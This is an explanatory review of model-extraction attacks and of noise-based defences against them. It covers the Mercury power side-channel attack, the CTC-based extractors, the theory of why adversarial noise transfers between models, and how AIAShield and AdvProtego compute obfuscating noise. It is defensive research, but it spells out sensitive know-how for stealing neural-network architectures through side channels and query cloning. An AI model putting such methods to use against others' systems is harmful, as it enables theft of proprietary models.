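# Transferability of defences across surrogate and target models in black-box model extraction

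## What is being protected, and what does the defender not know?

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone without access to the files that store it. The attacker infers the model's design or behaviour from the answers it returns or the electricity it draws. One family of defences adds a small, calculated disturbance to what the attacker observes, so that the attacker's own analysis model gives a wrong result. The owner needs a model to calculate this disturbance but does not have the attacker's, so the owner uses a stand-in and hopes that a disturbance that misleads the stand-in will also mislead the attacker's model. How well the defence works depends on this carry-over, which researchers call *transfer*.

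A trained neural network has two things worth copying. The architecture is the number, type, size and order of its layers. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published attacks that rely on physical measurements and found that every attack on the parameters either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker already knew it. An attacker can also use the architecture without the parameters to fool an image classifier, by training a look-alike with the same architecture and preparing doctored images on it. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), 75.9% of targeted attacks succeeded when they used an extracted architecture, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% without knowledge of the architecture.

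### Three routes to a copy

A computation unintentionally leaks information through side channels such as power consumption, electromagnetic emission, timing, and memory and cache activity. Different layers load the hardware differently, so a recording of these signals made while the protected model runs (a *side-channel trace*) carries information about the order of its layers. The attacker trains a separate network, an *extractor*, to turn such traces into layer sequences.

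Many companies sell a model's answers through an application programming interface (API), which an attacker can also use to copy the model. In the usual procedure, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, the attacker sends queries and trains a *clone* on the pairs of queries and answers, choosing later queries based on earlier answers so that fewer are needed. The clone may have a quite different architecture from the original, as long as it gives the same answers.

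A language model's answers are long texts, and another language model, called a *student*, can train on them directly. Zhao and colleagues cite work that achieved performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, with minimal resources.

### Two black boxes

On all three routes, the protected model is a black box to the attacker, who cannot see its layers or weights. The attacker's extractor is also a black box to the defender. In the side-channel setting, the extractor is a function *f* that takes a trace *T* and returns an architecture, and the attack works when *f*(*T*) = *M*, the architecture of the protected model. The defender adds noise δ to the trace, aiming for *f*(*T* + δ) ≠ *M*. The defender knows *M* and can record *T*, but *f* is on the attacker's computer, so the defender does not know its layers, its weights, the traces it was trained on, or any filtering the attacker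 applies beforehand.

Two defences from one research group, AIAShield and AdvProtego, are designed to work despite this ignorance. In the AIAShield paper, *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) let the defender take a *surrogate model* from the internet or train one from scratch. In *AdvProtego*, Yan, Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker may be on site or remote, and that the defender is an ordinary user who can run circuits or programs on the machine but cannot alter its operating system or firmware. The defender records traces of the protected model, trains a surrogate *g* on them and calculates the noise on *g*, so only experiment can show whether the noise works on *f*.

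The words "surrogate" and "target" mean different things in different papers. In attack papers, the surrogate belongs to the attacker. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the word for a local imitation of the victim on which the attacker prepares further attacks. In AIAShield and AdvProtego, the surrogate belongs to the defender and imitates the extractor. The meaning of "target" varies even more. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, it is the model under attack. Writers on transfer use it for the unseen model that the noise must mislead, which here is the attacker's. The AdvProtego paper uses it both for the model under protection and for the poor architecture that the defender would like the extractor to output. The table assigns one term to each meaning.

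| Term | Whose it is | Role | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Defender's | The model that the attacker wants to copy | Victim model, target model |
| Surrogate model | Defender's | Stand-in on which the defender calculates the noise | Attack Model (in AdvProtego) |
| Attacker's model (extractor, clone or student) | Attacker's | Unseen model that the noise must mislead | Target, attack model, substitute model |
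| Decoy architecture | Chosen by the defender | Poor architecture towards which the noise steers the extractor | Target model |

### Evasion and poisoning

Noise can reach the attacker's model before or after its training ends, and the defender's task differs accordingly.

An extractor's weights are fixed once training ends, so a defender can make it return a wrong sequence by slightly altering the trace. This is *evasion*, the technique that makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Side-channel noise works this way as long as the attacker trained on clean traces, which is normally the case because attackers record their training traces from their own networks, on hardware with no defence running.

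In *poisoning*, a clone or student model learns from the altered answers during training, and the noise does harm only if its effect remains in the finished weights. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), who built a poisoning defence named ModelGuard, argue that earlier methods balanced protection and usefulness poorly and could not stop the latest attackers, who adapt to the defence. Usefulness is harder to preserve here than in the side-channel case because paying customers also receive the altered answers, whereas noise on a power line is meant to leave the protected model's output unchanged.

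How much the surrogate must get right depends on the type of defence. For evasion, it must respond to a noisy trace roughly as the finished extractor does. Poisoning requires more, because the surrogate must stand in for a whole course of training, with starting weights, data order and learning rate that the defender never sees. A side-channel attacker can also move from the evasion case to the poisoning case by collecting protected traces and training on them.

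### The Mercury attack

The group that developed AIAShield had earlier built the kind of attack it defends against. In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the architecture of neural networks running on the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source hardware design. They implemented the NVDLA on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Cloud providers can rent out parts of one FPGA to several customers at once. The customers' circuits are logically separate but share the wiring that supplies power, which the attack exploits.

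When a circuit switches heavily, the supply voltage drops elsewhere on the chip. The drop equals *IR* + *L*·d*i*/d*t*, where *I* is the current and *R* and *L* are the resistance and inductance of the wiring. The second term grows when the current changes faster, so it follows switching activity. Logic gates slow down as their voltage falls, and the attacker measures the slowdown with a *time-to-digital converter*. In this sensor, a clock signal runs along a chain of buffers, and each readout records how far the signal has travelled, which is less when the voltage is lower. The readouts form the power trace, which the attacker collects with their own circuit, without physical access to the board.

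The attack has two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs networks of known architecture on a similar board and records traces as they run. Yan and colleagues generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers and recorded about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces for each. One trace can hold more than 300,000 readouts. They kept the 150,000 from the part with visible activity, averaged them in groups of 50 and normalised the result.

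Each trace has a sequence of labels. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input, have twelve possible labels, one for each combination of four filter sizes and three output widths. Pooling layers (which shrink the data), fully connected layers, ReLU and softmax have one label each. The random networks also varied in pooling size and in the width of the fully connected layers, but the labels don't include either, so Mercury recovers only part of each network's architecture.

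In the exploitation phase, the attacker places the sensor on the same FPGA as the protected model, records a single run on one input, and feeds the trace to the extractor. The team also tabulated earlier attacks, and those with a stated figure needed between 50 and 60,000 runs.

### From a long trace to a short list of layers

Mercury has to turn about 3,000 averaged values into a list of at most 16 labels, and nothing in the trace marks where one layer ends and the next begins. It has two alternative extractors, which handle this differently.

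The CNN-RNN-CTC extractor passes the trace through three convolutional layers, which pick out local shapes, and then through two recurrent layers, which carry information along the trace in both directions. For each time step, or frame, it outputs probabilities over 17 labels: the 16 layer labels and a *blank*, which stands for no layer at all. *Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), a method from speech recognition, then converts frames into a layer sequence by two rules. Adjacent repeats merge into one, and blanks drop out. Suppose the likeliest labels in eight frames are these, with a dash for the blank:

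conv, conv, –, conv, relu, relu, –, pool

Merging repeats gives conv, –, conv, relu, –, pool. Removing the blanks leaves four layers: conv, conv, relu, pool. Without the first blank, the three convolution frames would merge into a single layer.

Many frame sequences collapse to the same list, and CTC adds up their probabilities. For example, in a two-frame trace, the extractor might assign conv a probability of 0.6 and blank 0.4 in the first frame, and 0.5 each in the second. Three frame sequences collapse to "one convolutional layer": conv–conv (0.3), conv–blank (0.3) and blank–conv (0.2). That list has a total probability of 0.8, and the empty list has the remaining 0.2. Training minimises −log *P*(*L*\*|*T*), where *L*\* is the true list of layers, so the attacker never has to mark where each layer lies in the trace. At inference, a beam search looks for the list with the highest total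 probability, following only the most promising partial lists.

With this way of decoding, the effect of noise on the extractor's output depends on which frames it changes. Turning one frame in the middle of a long run of conv into a blank splits one layer into two, but extending the run over a few neighbouring blanks leaves the output the same.

Mercury's other extractor is a small Transformer, a network that uses learned attention weights to set how much each part of the input counts towards each part of the output. A convolution condenses the trace, one encoder layer turns it into an internal representation, and one decoder layer outputs the labels one at a time, each conditional on those before it. This extractor does not merge frames. The attention weights also show which stretch of the trace the output depends on most. The largest weights are usually very near the beginning, and Yan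 and colleagues suspect that the leak occurs when the processor sends each layer's settings to the accelerator, before the main computation starts.

CTC was not new to this use. Hu and colleagues had applied it four years earlier to graphics processors (GPUs), in a method they later named DeepSniffer. A GPU splits each layer into small programs, or kernels, and one convolution can produce more than ten of them. For each kernel the method takes six measurements of duration, memory traffic and data dependence, and a recurrent network with CTC turns the series into layers. The team trained and validated it on 8,500 random networks and then tested it on well-known ones. Its error was 0.020 on VGG16, a plain chain of layers, 0.040 on ResNet34 and 0.132 on the much more tangled NASNet-large. (They emulated the tapping of the memory bus with Nvidia's profiling software.)

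Much of that accuracy comes from context, because some layer sequences are more common than others. A convolution often precedes a normalisation step or a ReLU, and a fully connected layer seldom follows a convolution directly. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel on its own, the error rose from 0.18 on simple chains to 0.5 on networks with branches. With the recurrent network and CTC, it rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

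### How accurate is Mercury without any defence?

The error rate in these experiments is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the extracted sequence into the true one, divided by the length of the true one. Yan and colleagues ran their random networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

| Extractor | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test |
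|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-RNN-CTC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports an error below 1%, but the lowest of the four test errors is 2%. The other three are around 15%, or one to two wrong layers in a ten-layer network.

Even the 2% error may be unreliable. The team varied the number of convolutional layers in the CNN-RNN-CTC extractor from one to five and obtained test errors of 0.15, 0.14, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.12. When they varied the width of the recurrent layers, one setting again reached 0.02 and the other four lay between 0.15 and 0.19. A real effect of depth or width is unlikely to produce one isolated dip in each series, so a lucky training run is at least as likely an explanation. Elsewhere in the same paper, the extractor's clean error is 0.05 in one experiment and 0.14 in another. How much a defence appears to multiply the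 error depends heavily on which of these figures is the baseline.

The test is also easy because, by the team's description, the training and test traces come from the same 160 networks. The error therefore measures how well the extractor handles a new recording of an architecture it was trained on. DeepSniffer, by contrast, was tested on published architectures that were not among its random training networks.

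In another experiment, the team added random Gaussian noise to the traces. The error rose from 0.05 to 0.09 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, to 0.20 at 30 and to 0.71 at 10, where the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. The team calls the extractor robust, but the error has already quadrupled at 30 decibels, where the noise has only a thousandth of the signal's power. Random noise therefore does protect against extraction if the defender can add enough of it, and calculated noise has to raise the error more at the same power to be worth using.

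In the other experiment, they moved the sensor to five other positions on the chip. The error of the CNN-RNN-CTC extractor rose from 0.14 to between 0.25 and 0.51. After they added some traces from each position to the training data, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.23. An extractor can fail merely because the traces look different from those it trained on, and a little retraining removes much of the added error.

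### What side channels reach in 2025 and 2026

Mercury's networks were small and convolutional. Newer attacks also cover transformers, the architecture behind language models, and some need far less access. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only the power and temperature readings that Nvidia GPUs show to ordinary users, sampled about seven times a second. Transformers produce a staircase pattern in these readings. On custom-built models, the classifier identified the number of attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) with 100% accuracy and the number of layers with 96% to 100%. On eight public language models, it identified the model family with 89% accuracy on average. In each case the classifier chose among configurations in its training data, which is a weaker result than reconstructing an unknown sequence of layers.

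Xiao and colleagues reconstruct unknown architectures, including ones with transformer layers, from a GPU's electromagnetic signals. Their system, ModelSpy, picks up these signals with an antenna up to six metres away, even through a wall. It identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and their sizes and other settings with 94.0%. Because labelled antenna recordings are laborious to collect, the team first trained the extractor on records of memory activity, which rises and falls with the electromagnetic signal, and then adjusted it on a small set of real recordings.

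Running the model inside protected hardware has not stopped the leak either. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues attacked models inside Intel SGX enclaves, regions of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Their attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the enclave after nearly every instruction and times each step. The attack recovered the architectures of models built with three common software libraries with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy. The attacker must know which library and version the model uses.

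Some of the newest work on language models has other aims. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering users' prompts and the model's output from electromagnetic traces, rather than extracting the model. *Kraken* (2026) studies the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a GPU, and calculates that an attacker would have to try 5,106 candidate values within a plausible range for each weight.

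Trying candidates is far harder for a whole network than for one weight. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements, who can recover a key for AES, the standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. To build a copy that only matches the original's accuracy, the attacker needs 5,000 traces for a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11. For ResNet-18, a modest network by current standards, 200,000 are not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone takes more than ten million traces. Attackers still cannot recover the exact weights of a realistic network, but Mercury can recover a layer sequence from one recording, so AIAShield and AdvProtego protect the layer sequence.

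## Why can noise computed on one model mislead another?

Two networks often fail on the same altered input, even when their layers and weights differ. Research on image classifiers has produced two main explanations. The first compares the two networks' gradients to estimate how much harm the noise does. The second uses what networks learn from their data to explain why their gradients should be similar. The same mathematics applies here, although in that research an attacker adds the noise to fool someone else's classifier, while here the defender adds it to fool the attacker's extractor.

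### Noise along the surrogate's gradient

An extractor's training minimises the loss ℓ(*T*) = −log *P*(*M*|*T*), where *M* is the true layer sequence. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each number in the trace, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. Call the gradient of the attacker's model *g*ₐ. Small noise δ changes the attacker's loss by approximately the sum of each noise value times the matching gradient entry:

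ℓₐ(*T* + δ) − ℓₐ(*T*) ≈ δ · *g*ₐ

The defender does not know *g*ₐ but can calculate *g*ₛ, the gradient of the surrogate on the same trace. Among all noise of length ε (the square root of the sum of its squared values), the surrogate's loss rises fastest for noise that points along *g*ₛ. The defender therefore chooses δ = ε*g*ₛ/‖*g*ₛ‖, which gives

rise in the attacker's loss ≈ ε · ‖*g*ₐ‖ · cos θ

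where ‖*g*ₐ‖ is the length of the attacker's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the surrogate is an exact copy of the attacker's model, the cosine is 1 and the rise is as large as it can be. At a cosine of 0 the noise has no effect, and below 0 it helps the attacker. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and pointed out that the cosine is the fraction of the maximum harm that survives the move from one model to the other.

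Mercury's extractors take about 3,000 numbers as input after averaging. Suppose that an extractor gives the true sequence a probability of 0.6, that its gradient has length 20 and that the noise has length 0.5. Noise perfectly aligned with the gradient would raise the loss by 10, which divides the probability by about 22,000. If the cosine between the noise and the gradient were 0.1, the loss would rise by 1 and the probability would fall to 0.22.

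Random noise of the same length does much less, because two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is zero on average and typically about 1/√3000, or 0.018, in size. The loss then rises or falls by about 0.18, with equal probability, which moves the model's probability to roughly 0.50 or 0.72. To match the effect of a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1, random noise would need about 5.5 times the amplitude, or 30 times the power.

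AIAShield's untargeted noise uses a variant of this method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the same amount. The harm depends on how many signs the surrogate's gradient shares with the attacker's. If all entries of the attacker's gradient are equally large, the noise needs 1,650 matching signs out of 3,000 to have 10% of its maximum effect. Random signs would match in about 1,500 places, give or take 27. Noise can therefore transfer even if the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign at 45% of the points in the trace.

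### What the approximation leaves out

The formula assumes the attacker's gradient stays constant as the noise grows. Demontis and colleagues expect this to hold for small noise, or for larger noise if the model is nearly linear. Extractors are far from linear, and effective noise may not be small. Under the formula, random noise should lower the loss on about half of all traces, yet Gaussian noise with a tenth of the signal's power raised Mercury's error to 0.71. Small increases and decreases in loss can't easily explain an error that large, so the curvature of the loss probably contributes at that noise level.

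A higher loss also does not guarantee a different output. In the example above, the true sequence is still the most likely output at a probability of 0.22 if every other sequence has a lower probability. Some changes may also disappear during CTC decoding, leaving the output the same.

The formula also describes one trace and one ideal noise pattern. Each run of the protected model gives a slightly different trace with its own gradient, so AdvProtego builds universal noise from many recordings. This noise has to align with the attacker's gradient on runs the defender has not recorded. Because of hardware limits, Yan and colleagues also mask out parts of the trace they cannot alter and round the noise to the discrete levels their equipment can produce. Both steps turn the noise away from the surrogate's gradient, which the formula does not account for.

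### Three factors and how well they predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer. The length of the attacked model's gradient and the cosine between the gradients come directly from the formula. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as its variance at a given input when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. Noise computed in many small steps moves the input towards a peak in the surrogate's loss. If the peaks move with each new training set, another model is unlikely to have one in the same place.

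Their main test used images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, with 784 pixels each. They trained the surrogate and the attacked model on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the attacked model. They used six types of classifier, each in two versions, with weak or strong regularisation (a restraint on complexity that produces smoother functions). They repeated everything ten times.

Gradient length had a large effect. The team calculated noise of length 1 on the attacked model itself. A weakly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight boundary, then misclassified 96% of the images, while the strongly regularised version, which has smaller gradients, misclassified 19%. For neural networks the rates were closer, at roughly a third and a fifth. Gradient length depends only on the attacker's model, so a defender cannot increase it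 by choosing a better surrogate. Noise can therefore harm the attacker's model more than the surrogate if the attacker's model has a long enough gradient to make up for imperfect alignment.

The cosine predicted transfer well. Across all pairs of models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of the maximum error that remained after transfer. In a second experiment, on detecting malicious Android apps, the correlation was 0.69 when the noise changed five of the 5,000 yes-or-no features.

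Two models of the same design did not always have a high cosine similarity. Linear SVMs trained on different images had an average cosine of 0.14 when weakly regularised and 0.88 when strongly regularised. For neural networks, the corresponding averages were 0.65 and 0.80. Even 0.14 is about four times the typical value for random directions in 784 dimensions.

Surrogates with lower variability produced noise that transferred better. The table gives the average error that each surrogate's noise of length 2 caused across all attacked models. Each range covers surrogates trained on the full 5,900 images and on a fifth of them.

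| Surrogate | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22–41% | 64–69% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 31–51% | 51–57% |
| Ridge classifier (linear) | 18–21% | 39–43% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 57% | 64–68% |
| Neural network | 55–56% | 58–66% |

Regularisation helped every type of surrogate, but it helped neural networks least, and extractors are neural networks. The networks in this experiment had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and classified inputs into two classes. None had recurrent or attention layers or produced a sequence, so the numbers cannot be applied to extractors.

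The gradient account does not explain why noise transfers to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. Noise of length 1 from other models made them misclassify 42% to 54% of the images. When the team inspected the trees, they found one that separated the digits by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002. The noise had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Almost any noise that changes most pixels might have done the same, so a high error after transfer is not in itself evidence of aligned gradients.

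### Shared features

The gradient account does not explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces an early explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, who suggested that the noise aligns closely with the model's weights. The paper also cites later work that found this did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

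*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a more influential explanation, based on the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst noise of a permitted size. Some useful features are not robust, because a little noise can reverse their correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will tend to learn the same non-robust features, so noise that reverses those correlations will fool both.

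Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are real patterns in the data. They slightly altered each training image until a trained network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a ship might be labelled "frog" while still looking like a ship. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

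Some of that accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the noise, and a response by Goh found a small effect from such leakage. A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the noise must have contained patterns that help predict the class.

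To link this to transfer, the team trained five different architectures on the second set of relabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often noise computed on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures are few for a correlation, but a result from Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, also supports the link. Nakkiran deliberately constructed noise that did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from it. Noise can therefore exploit either a shared pattern or a peculiarity of one network, and only the first kind should transfer.

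The shared-features account partly fits extractors. The attacker and the defender both train on recordings from the same type of accelerator, and any extractor must use some of the leakage to be accurate. If both average their recordings as Mercury does, they also discard the same fast fluctuations, which leaves fewer features on which their extractors can differ.

Two extractors can use different parts of the same leak. Mercury's Transformer relied mostly on the beginning of the trace. If a CNN-RNN-CTC extractor relied on later parts instead, both could be accurate while sharing few features. Mercury was also tested on the same networks it was trained on, so an extractor could partly recognise whole networks instead of individual layers. Many different features can identify a familiar trace, so two extractors may rely on different ones.

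### Newer theory and tests

Researchers still disagree about what causes transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several explanations, including similar gradients, fragile features, simpler surrogates and large regions of the input space where many models fail. It also notes conflicting results on flatness.

The idea behind flatness resembles Demontis and colleagues' point about variability. Noise that fools the surrogate only at one exact point may miss on a slightly different model, whereas noise surrounded by equally harmful noise has some margin for error. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods measured flatness too narrowly, either by comparing the loss at nearby points or by looking for small gradients nearby. Methods that look for small gradients can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep slopes, which the team calls deceptive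 flatness. They combined the two measures and obtained better transfer than six earlier methods on images from an ImageNet-style set. Their work covers only untargeted noise.

Mathematical guarantees are available, but they depend on conditions that a defender cannot check. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on a 2021 theorem by Yang and colleagues, which gives an upper limit on the success of untargeted transfer. The theorem assumes that both models are smooth, that their gradients have a maximum size and that the noise is small. The limit depends on similarity through the factor 1 + √((1 + *S*)/2), where *S* is the highest cosine between the gradients of the two models. This factor falls by only 15%, from 2 for identical directions to 1.71 for perpendicular ones, so the theorem is a loose guide to how much alignment matters. An upper limit on success is also of little use to a defender,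 who needs to know how often the noise will fail.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds how badly the noise can do on unseen models, using its performance on a set of surrogates, the sharpness of their loss around the noise, the discrepancy between the surrogates and the unseen models, and two technical terms. A defender can calculate the first two from the surrogates. Estimating the discrepancy requires knowledge of the extractors that attackers use, so the bound gives a defender no guarantee without assumptions about those extractors.

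Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of alignment in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They studied image classifiers defended by filters that try to remove noise from an image before it is classified. They calculated noise through one such filter and tested it on others, changing no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness steps. The noise succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. They also found that systems with the same type of defence were sensitive to similar parts of the input.

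The classifier behind the filters was always the same, which made the task easier than a defender's, because a defender's surrogate may differ from the attacker's model in every part. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier was not enough for noise to transfer well, since noise computed through weak filters transferred poorly to strong ones.

Their results also show that networks with similar architectures can differ in sensitivity. Transfer was weak between two networks of the same architecture when only one had been trained to resist noise, and it could be stronger between different architectures when both had been trained this way. An extractor with the same layers as the surrogate may therefore resist the noise if its owner trained it differently.

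Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers can mistake damage to an image for transfer. Many tests allow changes of up to 16 brightness steps, which can spoil an image for any classifier, whether or not the models share a weakness. Noise could spoil a power trace in the same way.

### Why untargeted noise transfers more easily

Untargeted noise succeeds if the attacker's model gives any wrong answer, but targeted noise has to produce one particular answer, so the surrogate and the attacker's model must agree on much more. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of the true sequence to 0.2 on both models. The decoy architecture has the highest probability on the surrogate, at 0.5, but on the attacker's model it has only 0.25 and a third sequence has 0.4. The attacker still gets a wrong architecture, but it isn't the decoy, so the noise works as an untargeted defence and fails as a targeted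 one.

An image classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong answers, whereas Mercury's 16 layer labels allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences for networks of 2 to 16 layers (although many would not make sensible networks). The decoys that Yan and colleagues used for AIAShield have two or three layers. To make the extractor report one of these decoys instead of a longer network, the noise has to hide most of the real layers, and any layer that remains visible prevents an exact match.

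Untargeted noise follows the gradient that lowers the probability of the true sequence, so it transfers when the same changes to the trace lower that probability in both the surrogate and the attacker's extractor. Both models have learned to use the leakage from the real layers, which is present in the trace. Targeted noise follows the gradient that raises the probability of the decoy. For it to transfer, both models must associate the same changes at each point in the trace with the leakage of a different network, and the attacker's extractor may never have been trained on a trace of the decoy.

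Tests on images show the same difference. Wang and colleagues found that most targeted attacks had a success rate near 0% on unseen models when changes were limited to 4 brightness steps. They consider that test too strict to be the main measure and recommend 16 steps for targeted noise. Even with the same extractor, the AIAShield team found that targeted noise calculated on separate recordings and then averaged worked poorly on new recordings. They describe it as "more sensitive and less general than the untargeted one".

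Targeted transfer is still possible. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network could learn the intended class from targeted noise, so the noise contained information about that class that was not specific to one model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, and uses this to produce targeted noise that transfers well between image classifiers. A decoy can also partly succeed, since a sequence can move closer to it without matching it.

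### Alignment between extractors has not been measured

The AIAShield paper cites Demontis and colleagues as grounds for expecting its noise to transfer. It shows that the noise raises the error of four other extractors more than random noise does, and AdvProtego repeats the comparison. Neither paper reports the cosine between the gradients of any two extractors, so the explanation that aligned gradients cause the transfer is inferred from work on images and other data.

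The comparison with random noise supports the inference because it makes excess power a less likely cause. The comparison is not conclusive, because calculated noise also differs from random noise in its shape over time. For example, long runs of the same value survive Mercury's averaging in groups of 50, while fast random changes largely cancel out. Playing the calculated noise at the wrong moment in the trace would separate the effect of its shape from the effect of its alignment with the gradient, because the shape would stay the same but most of the alignment would disappear.

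Measuring the cosine would take even less computation because, as Demontis and colleagues note, it requires only the gradients of both models on the same inputs and no simulated attack. Yan and colleagues had already trained the surrogate and the four other extractors and recorded the traces, so they could have calculated the cosine from those.

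## How is the noise computed and put into a real trace?

A defender using AIAShield (2023) starts much as an attacker using Mercury does, by recording power traces of known networks and training an extractor on them. AIAShield covers power traces on FPGAs. Its successor AdvProtego, listed in a hardware security conference's schedule (IEEE HOST, *HOST 2026 Program*, 2026), also covers processor caches and GPU memory.

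Both systems follow the same five steps:

1. The defender sets up a board with the same configuration as the real one, runs various networks on it and records their traces.
2. The defender trains a surrogate extractor on these traces.
3. The defender calculates noise on the surrogate, using traces of the protected model.
4. Software translates the noise values into commands for a noise generator.
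5. The generator carries out the commands on the real board while the protected model runs.

The defender completes the first four steps in advance, so the noise cannot adjust to anything that happens during the run. The noise also has to start at the right moment, because Yan and colleagues warn that even a small shift in time could make it ineffective. They tested AIAShield on 200 random networks built from the same kinds of layers as Mercury's. Their surrogate has the same layout as Mercury's CNN-RNN-CTC extractor.

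The power version assumes that attacker and defender share an FPGA. Yan and colleagues give Amazon's F1 service as an example, but Amazon still assigns each FPGA to one customer at a time, both in F1 and in the newer F2 (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026, *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*). So neither the attack nor the defence is directly possible there yet.

### Two objectives

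The defender can choose between two aims. *Model Similarity Reduction* makes the extracted architecture as different as possible from the real one, *M*:

maximise over δ: *L*(*f*(*T* + δ), *M*)

Here *L* is a distance between two architectures. *Model Utility Reduction* instead makes the extracted architecture as useless as possible:

minimise over δ: Acc(*f*(*T* + δ))

Acc is the test accuracy that the extracted architecture reaches after training.

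The second aim exists because a very different architecture can still perform well. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier that had 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was disguised as an architecture chosen only for being different. An attacker who extracted and trained the disguised architecture could reach 93.02%.

In both formulas, the defender has to replace the unknown extractor *f* with the surrogate *g*. *L* and Acc are still poorly suited to gradient-based optimisation, because the layer error *L* changes only in whole layers and measuring Acc would require training a new network for every candidate noise pattern.

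### The CTC loss replaces the layer error

A small change to a trace usually leaves the decoded sequence unchanged, so the edit distance stays the same and its gradient is zero. The CTC loss, −log *P*(*M*|*T*), responds to small changes because it depends on the label probabilities in every frame.

In the earlier two-frame trace, an extractor gives conv a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, with blank taking the rest. The total probability of "one convolutional layer" is 0.8. If noise lowers the first value to 0.5, the total falls to 0.75 and the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.29. The extractor still outputs one convolutional layer, so the edit distance is still 0, but the defender can tell from the higher loss that the noise is changing the probabilities in the right direction. If further noise lowers both values to 0.25, the total falls to 0.44. The empty list is now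 more likely, at 0.56, so the extractor no longer outputs the layer.

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, works back through the surrogate's layers to find how the loss changes with each number in the trace. Training uses gradients to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the trace changes.

For Model Similarity Reduction, the defender calculates the loss against the true sequence and raises that loss. This only approximates the stated aim, because the loss rises whenever the true sequence becomes less likely, even if the sequence that overtakes it differs by a single layer.

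### Finding the decoy

For Model Utility Reduction, the defender first looks for the worst architecture, *M*_w, and then steers the surrogate towards it:

minimise over δ: *L*(*g*(*T* + δ), *M*_w)

*Neural architecture search* normally automates the design of good networks. In the version that Yan and colleagues use, a recurrent network called the controller proposes an architecture, the software trains it, and the controller receives the validation accuracy *a* as a reward. Over many rounds, the controller learns to propose better architectures. To find a decoy, they replace the reward with 1 − *a*, so the controller learns to propose worse ones.

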